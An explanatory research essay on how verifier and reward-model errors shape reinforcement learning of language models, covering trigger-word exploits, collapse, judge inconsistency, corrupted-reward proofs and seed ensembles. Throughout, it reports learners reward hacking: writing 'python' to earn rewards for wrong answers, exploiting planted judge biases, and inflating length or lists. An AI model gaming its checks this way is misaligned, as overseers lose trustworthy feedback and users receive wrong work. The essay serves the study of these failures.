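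(1 − G − H) × (H − G).

The correct response, G, and an accepted error earn the same reward, so whichever starts out more common becomes more common relative to the other. If G starts at 20%, an accepted error's probability rises relative to G's if it starts at 30% and falls if it starts at 5%. Real language models are more complicated, because learning one response also changes the probability of similar ones.

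Verifier errors with a rare trigger can still make training collapse. Egashira and colleagues report complete collapse in a run where the verifier's false positive rate was very low at the start. The outcome also depends on the model being trained. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the trigger word "python", so it trained as if the verifier were perfect. But it collapsed when the verifier accepted near misses, unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%, whereas accepting near misses had only stalled the two base models.

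Errors can also interact. One verifier rejected outputs in English and accepted outputs containing "Certainly", with rejection taking priority when both rules applied. Under this verifier, Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same verifier.

### A trigger that works half the time

In an appendix, Egashira and colleagues describe triggers that work only with a certain probability. The resulting errors are between fresh and fixed. If the verifier accepts wrong answers containing "python" half the time, θ is 0.5 for those answers and zero for other wrong answers, much as with the cluster overseer.

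When the trigger "python" worked every time, both learners collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not end in full collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100 and reached a middling level. When the trigger worked 50% of the time, the learner didn't exploit it and trained almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

The average rewards suggest a reason. Suppose answers with made-up results are never correct, and the trigger works with probability p. Their average reward is then p, while the average reward for step-by-step answers equals their accuracy, which starts at about 0.2 and reaches 0.86 for Qwen under a perfect verifier. Step-by-step answers therefore earn more only once their accuracy exceeds p. This can't happen when p = 1, requires accuracy above 0.8 when p = 0.8, and happens much earlier when p = 0.5.

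Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the failure to exploit the 50% trigger to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage comes from correct verdicts, so it does not depend on how often the trigger works. The comparison of rewards explains the failure better, and it agrees with the condition derived for Christiano's claim about rewards, where a limit on θ at every output protects the learner even if the errors cluster.

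Using a perfect verifier occasionally similarly lowers the average reward for exploiting a trigger. If every second step uses the perfect verifier, a wrong answer with "python" earns 0.5 on average, which was low enough to prevent collapse. If only every tenth step does, the answer earns 0.9 on average, about as much as either model could earn by calculating even after ideal training. The learner then still collapsed, only slightly more slowly.

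When verifier errors caused a plateau, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to turn most of the plateau into a delay. In most cases the learner kept using the trigger but combined it with correct calculations. The faulty verifier then accepted every output, which gave the learner no training signal, so nearly all further learning came from the one step in ten with correct verdicts.

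### A smaller region that does more harm

A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers can produce a less accurate learner. Egashira and colleagues found this when they took the verifier that accepts near misses and removed half of its accepted range, so that it accepted them only above the right answer or only below it. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes on any fixed set of answers, but the learner ended up less accurate than with the full range, and the difference was especially large for OLMo.

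Suppose the right answer is 100 and the learner's answers scatter by up to 5 on either side of the number it aims for. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming for 100 always succeeds, and the learner gains nothing by aiming elsewhere or being more precise. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, aiming for 100 succeeds about half the time while aiming for 105 always succeeds, so the learner earns more by overshooting.

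A developer who compared the two verifiers on the learner's early answers would choose the one that does more harm.

### Systematic errors that are hard to exploit

Some errors depend on a property of the output that the learner cannot easily control. When the verifier accepted all answers within a certain range of lengths, its false positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and the training curves looked delayed. The curves were closer to a plateau when the range was wide or near the length of the learner's usual answers, since the learner could produce answers of those lengths with little adjustment.

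Wrong answer keys are another kind of systematic error. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes over 12,769 maths problems whose keys were wrong answers the same model had given earlier. The keys came from other researchers, who had reported that training on entirely wrong answers worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang first removed the keys that turned out to be right, which were at least 16% of the original set.

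Training on these wrong keys instead of correct ones lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and by between 8.5 and 10.0 points on two groups of competition problems. The drop grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. The final model was still about as good as one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box, so training on wrong keys did not cause a collapse.

When a problem's answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts only the wrong answers that match the key. If 30% of the learner's wrong answers match, the false negative rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.3. J, which is 1 minus both rates, is then −0.3, so the reward pushes the learner towards the wrong answer in the key. Zhu and Kang tested a method that corrects for random errors on data where half the keys were wrong. It did no better than ordinary GRPO, even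 though they gave it the true error rate.

Gupta and Joshi are only partly right to classify these as errors the learner cannot exploit. The learner earned 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones. The wrong keys were its own earlier mistakes, so it was already likely to repeat them. However, it could not find one behaviour, such as writing "python", that would earn a reward on every problem.

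Errors that people make when preparing data do similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 62% of 600 examples from a dataset used to train models to turn questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Tests for computer programs provide a milder case. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 Python tasks with two sources of reward: the original tests, about three per task, and a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. If the original tests accept a wrong program once, they accept it every time it appears, so their errors are deterministic.

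They made the learner look 8.37 points better during training than it was. On new tasks, however, the learner trained on them was only 0.20 points worse than the one trained on the larger set, and the data were consistent with a loss of at most 0.75 points. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward was as high in the first few steps as later on. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

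A likely reason is that the learner would need a different wrong program for each task, and a correct program gets the same reward. The results cover 400 training steps and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't rule out exploitation by stronger learners. Zhang also found that weak tests can be located in advance with little compute, by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model. These samples predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

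### Structure and rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a verifier's errors determines how they affect training, and the error rate determines how severe the effect is. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the learner can trigger at will may cause a plateau or a collapse, even if they are rare at the start. Systematic errors that the learner cannot trigger gradually reduce accuracy or do limited damage.

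Experiments with language models as judges fit this account. Such judges tend to err by accepting too much, and many of them approve certain outputs that have no real content. In one experiment, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the learner had found such outputs. In another, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Learners exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

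A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. In one comparison, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate verifier raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

The evidence has gaps. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a learner, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi compare the direction but not the size of effects across studies. They also note that nobody has yet extended the theory of random errors to errors that a learner can exploit.

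The verifier's error rate still matters, but only on the outputs the learner comes to produce. Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points. The "python" trigger lowered it by 85 points because the verifier always accepted (θ = 1) a kind of wrong answer that was easy to write.

### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to find such errors by studying the training data when the verifier's verdicts never change. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones.

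In one experiment, the learner replaces a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checks only the last two digits. Two people watching this training could disagree about whether the verifier errs. Someone who thinks every digit must be right would regard many accepted responses as wrong, while someone who thinks only the last two digits matter would regard the verifier as perfect. The verdicts can't settle this disagreement, because they would be the same whoever was right.

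The proof takes any two definitions of correctness that are compatible with the verdicts and compares a training run under each. Both runs start from the same model and use the same random choices. If their records agree so far, the learner receives the same next problem and writes the same response in both runs. The verifier then returns the same verdict, so the training program makes the same update. By induction, the records always agree. They may include every response, verdict, probability and gradient, since none of these depends on which definition is correct. An alarm that goes off under one definition therefore also goes off under the second, even if the verifier makes no mistakes under the second.

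Knowing that the verifier makes some mistakes is not enough to identify which accepted responses are wrong. Suppose the accepted responses fall into two groups. One definition of correctness makes the first group correct and the second wrong, and another does the reverse. Both definitions fit the same record, and any rule that picks out the wrong responses under one picks out the correct responses under the other.

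The same swap shows why no adjustment to training that relies only on the record is guaranteed to help. Making the second group less likely improves the model under one definition but makes correct responses less likely under the other. This also applies to the common penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits how much the learner changes but not in which direction.

These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible definition of correctness, but someone may still be able to spot a particular error. Anyone who reads a few answers from the "python" runs and can do the sums will see that they are wrong, by using knowledge that the record does not contain.

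Fresh errors are easier to detect than fixed ones because a developer can submit the same response again and compare the verdicts. If the verifier errs on a response independently with probability 20% each time, two verdicts disagree 32% of the time, and five verdicts include at least one disagreement 67% of the time. Fixed errors, including a seed overseer's, never cause such disagreement.

Disagreement shows that some verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. If the definition of correctness were reversed, a verifier that is wrong 20% of the time would be wrong 80% of the time. To trust the majority, the developer must still assume that the verifier is right more often than not.

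Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) used a similar argument nine years earlier in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They imagined a household robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its reward sensor. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only a possibly corrupted version. They distinguished this corruption from ordinary noise, which averages out because the observed reward is right on average.

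For any such world there is a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, while the corruption changes so that the agent sees exactly the same rewards. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false. Because the agent behaves the same way in both worlds, its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step. Without some limit on the corruption, no agent can therefore guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

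### Adding information about correctness

Moya and colleagues' solution is to check whether some of the accepted responses are really correct. These audits rule out every definition of correctness that contradicts their results. Moya and colleagues then use the results to change how the learner trains.

The simplest change would be to make the audited errors less likely. But similar responses share the same underlying parameters, so this could also make correct responses less likely. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the change that would affect how often the verifier accepts the learner's responses. Since all accepted responses are either correct or wrong, and the correction leaves their total probability alone, whatever it takes from the wrong ones goes to the correct ones. In symbols, the correction is

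u = −λ P ∇H.

Here ∇H is the direction in which the probability of audited errors rises fastest, P removes the component that would change the acceptance rate, and λ sets the strength.

Accepted errors are guaranteed to become less common, and correct responses more common, whenever the correction is stronger than the effect of the verifier's rewards. The proof assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the learner produces. Auditing fewer errors can be enough if the audited ones point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

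In the digit experiment, each problem included a hint with only the last two digits right, and copying it was enough to pass the verifier. The model, Qwen2-0.5B, had first been trained on a mixture of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When every accepted response was audited, 97.2% were correct, and when a random quarter were audited, 95.2% were correct.

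Auditing a quarter of the responses was enough here because most of the problem came from one error, copying the hint. Varied errors would be harder to cover. The correction also relies on the audits being right.

Everitt and colleagues consider a different case, in which an agent can learn about the reward in one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. They prove that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where at most q states are corrupt. If at most one state is corrupt, observations from three states are enough, because at least two must be correct and the agent can use the value that the majority report.

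This majority works because the corruption depends on where the robot is when it receives the information, not on what the information is about. It would not correct a person in the kitchen who is mistaken about showers.

### Not choosing the best-looking option

Without extra information, even a few corrupt states can make an agent lose almost all the available reward. Everitt and colleagues construct a world with, say, 1,000 states, of which at most two are corrupt. An agent given this limit and designed to maximise the true reward, not the observed one, can still lose 0.999 of a possible reward of 1 at every step. It has no way to identify the corrupt states, so it settles on the state with the highest observed reward, which may be corrupt.

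They propose quantilisation as a remedy, in which the agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward reaches a threshold. In the example, the best threshold is about 0.955. If rewards are spread evenly, about 45 states reach it. At most two of these are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most 4.5%, and its average loss is at most 0.087. The 4.5% is an instance of the earlier bound Kε, where ε is 0.2% and K is about 22 because the agent spreads its choice over 45 states instead of concentrating on one.

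This works only if good states far outnumber corrupt ones. An agent that picked at random from the outputs the faulty arithmetic checker accepts would still nearly always be wrong, because wrong answers containing "python" vastly outnumber all correct answers.

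## Retraining the overseer with a new seed

Moya and colleagues proved that the training record can't reveal the errors of a verifier that never changes. But a developer can redraw the overseer's random choices and see which errors disappear. Calling the same model again takes the least compute. Repeating its fine-tuning, the last stage of training, with a new seed takes more, and repeating its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, takes the most.

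### Calling the same judge again

Judges differ greatly in how often a second call changes their verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gave four language models the same comparisons ten times each, at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, any two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, depending on the test. The changes were concentrated on a minority of items. On the items where Gemini's verdict changed at all, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

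Other studies found less agreement. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of chatbot conversations gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) examined a judge whose scores guided a program as it revised its output. The judge scored each of 312 cases three times under identical conditions, and the three scores agreed in 68.6% of them. All three scorings put the same version, or tied versions, on top for only 16 of the 39 tables.

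### Why temperature zero is not quite deterministic

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. The program running the model divides these scores by the temperature, turns the results into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. If the scores for "A" and "B" differ by 1 and no other token is likely, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 99.995% of the time at temperature 0.1. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

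This removes the random choice, but the scores can still vary slightly. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change that order. Some models also send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, and other users' requests may affect which parts handle it. Ayyagari took these explanations from earlier work and did not test them.

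A tiny change in the scores affects which token the judge picks only when two tokens are nearly tied, but one changed token can alter everything the judge writes afterwards. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found instability near such ties in Jev, a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. In five identical passes over one set of answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, and the average probability for each of those verdicts was between 0.4 and 0.6.

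Setting the temperature to zero reduces inconsistency more for some judges than for others. In Yagubyan's experiment, it cut the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's own majority verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Shuffling the order of the answers may explain some of the remaining inconsistency. Sunkavalli attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated essay scores to the temperature, depending on the judge. But changing the temperature had little effect on how harsh each judge was on average, shifting its severity by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

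### Agreement and accuracy

The table compares three judges on 100 right-or-wrong questions.

| Judge | Accuracy of one call | Two calls agree | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 80 questions, always wrong on 20 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Always right on 60 questions, always wrong on 40 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Right with probability 80% on every question | 80% | 68% | 89.6% |

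The first two judges each give the same answer to a question on every call, but their accuracy differs by 20 points. The third gives inconsistent answers on a third of the questions, yet is the most accurate after a vote. Agreement between calls shows how much randomness voting can remove, not how many errors a judge makes.

A real judge can resemble the second one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 16 judges for consistency at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, scoring 0.992 out of 1. But when they showed it every pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. It was also among the least accurate judges on a harder test.

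Calling a judge twice on each question gives enough data to bound how much majority voting can change its accuracy. If a judge answers a question correctly with probability q, taking the majority of three calls changes its accuracy on that question by q(1 − q)(2q − 1). The size of this change is at most q(1 − q), which is half the probability that two calls disagree. Liu (2026) concludes in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that three votes can change overall accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate. If Gemini's calls on the same item are independent, its 4.9% disagreement rate on Arena-Hard limits the change to about 2.5 percentage points. For Claude Haiku, the limit is below 0.1 points.

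Majority votes over repeated calls to the same judge are much less accurate than they would be if the errors were independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled judges repeatedly at temperature 0.7 and took majority votes. On a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the errors of repeated calls had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions of a vote's accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a formula that includes the correlation. By that formula, a judge that is right 80% of the time and has an error correlation of 0.7 reaches 80.5% with three votes, compared with 89.6% if its errors were independent.

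Raising the temperature increases the gain from voting, but partly by adding errors for the vote to remove. When Liu raised the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0 on one task, the gain from five votes rose from −0.06 to 2.57 points, while the accuracy of a single call fell.

### Where the seeds enter a reward model

A reward model usually computes its score without sampling any words, so scoring the same input again gives the same result, apart from possible rounding differences, and the model's randomness comes from training.

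In pretraining, a neural network starts from random parameters and learns to predict missing text. The pretraining seed sets those starting values and can also determine which text the network is trained on. Developers then replace the part that predicts words with a reward head, which outputs a single score. They fine-tune the network on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. The fine-tuning seed sets the starting values of the reward head and the order of the pairs.

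The standard training formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the score. A response that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% probability of being chosen. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

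Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Two reward models could agree on every comparison even if one always gave scores 5 points higher on a certain prompt. This would make the lowest or median score of several models meaningless, so developers who combine models need to put them on a common scale. One way is to add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

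### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used that penalty in the first careful comparison of the two kinds of seed. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

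The seed hardly affected average accuracy. The largest models agreed with people on 71.4% of Reddit comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the 25 models. But the models made different choices when picking the best of many summaries. Given 16 candidates, two of the largest models picked the same summary 57% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't.

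Eisenstein and colleagues also let one reward model choose the best of 64 summaries and had the others score its choice. The last column below is calculated from their figures for the largest models.

| Reward model that scores the chosen summary | Average score | Share of the apparent gain that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The one that chose it | 2.88 | 0% |
| Same pretraining, new fine-tuning seed | 2.63 | 11% |
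| New pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 2.35 | 24% |

A summary picked at random scored 0.67, so the apparent gain was 2.21. About 11% of that gain came from the fine-tuning seed and another 13% from the pretraining seed. The other 76% remained after both seeds changed. Some of that is real quality and some is error common to all the models, and the comparison can't separate the two.

The shares are almost the same when the model chooses from only two summaries (10% and 24%). This fits a simple picture in which each score is a sum of three independent, normally distributed parts:

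score = common part + pretraining part + fine-tuning part.

Choosing the highest total raises each part in proportion to its variance, so the shares in the table estimate the variances. If the total variance is 100, the seeds contribute 13 + 11 = 24. Averaging five models leaves the common part unchanged but reduces the seeds' contribution to 13 + 11/5 = 15.2 if the models have the same pretraining, or to 24/5 = 4.8 if they have different pretraining.

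Eisenstein and colleagues found this order in actual ensembles. For each Reddit post, they chose the summary with the highest average score across five reward models from 64 candidates, then used a larger reward model to compare it with the original system's output. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with five pretraining seeds. The larger model was trained on the same human preferences, so it might share some of the errors. A separate language model not trained on those preferences also rated the pretraining ensemble highest on this task. On the assistant task, its ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of ensemble, though both beat single reward models.

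The seeds mattered more when a learner trained against the smallest reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the penalty for moving away from the learner's original behaviour. When they halved it from 0.05 to 0.025 on the assistant task, the larger model's rating of learners trained on single reward models fell from 1.03 to −0.35. The rating fell from 1.50 to 0.04 for learners trained on the fine-tuning ensemble, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 for those trained on the pretraining ensemble.

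### Errors that survive a new seed

Even the pretraining ensembles did not stop the learners from exploiting some errors:

- On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. It was about 8% in the human preference data, among both preferred and rejected answers.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
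- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to contradict the article.

People slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and training exaggerated this preference far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully on borderline cases but can all make the same mistake on outputs unlike their training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the learner towards such outputs.

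Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion two months earlier. Their five reward models shared the same pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning seed. They tried two methods of combining the scores: taking the lowest of the five, and subtracting a penalty when the scores disagreed. Both methods prevented the true score from declining when the ensemble chose among up to 12,500 answers. With reinforcement learning, both also needed a small penalty for departing from the original behaviour to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which reduced performance.

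The source of the preferences probably explains much of the difference. Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of people, both to label the training pairs and to measure success. If that model scored lists or long answers too highly, the same bias counted as correct in the models trained on its labels. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels at random, but random flips are unlikely to give five models the same bias. The experiments therefore tested whether an ensemble can remove errors relative to another reward model, not whether it can remove errors that reward models share.

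Much of the later work has also varied only the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than new pretraining. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three reward heads and found that it did about as well as three separate reward models, and that both did better than a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which ensembles that varied small add-ons to the network were harder to exploit than ensembles that varied only the heads.

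### When every seed makes the same mistake

Let π(x) be the share of seeds whose overseer misjudges input x, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If a developer trains a reward model with a new seed for every round of a learner's training, an error that would otherwise be fixed occurs almost independently in each round. A bad output with π(x) = 0.02 then earns a reward in about one round out of 50, so the learner gains little by repeating it.

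If π(x) = 1, the overseer gives the same wrong verdict on x with every seed, so the bad output receives a reward in every round. For the learner, the error then depends only on the input, as with the rule overseer.

Between these extremes, a majority vote among models with new seeds helps only where π(x) is below one half. Five models are too few to show that every seed leads to a particular mistake. Even if all five make it, the share of seeds that lead to it could be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level.

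A developer can find seed-specific errors by looking for outputs on which retrained models disagree. An error common to every seed causes no disagreement, so removing it requires changing something the seeds share, such as the preference data, the pretraining text or the network design. Even a different company's model may not be different enough. In Hossain and colleagues' main set of ten judges, errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so ten verdicts carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking for shared mistakes with a small set of examples with trusted answers, because those answers do not come from the judges.
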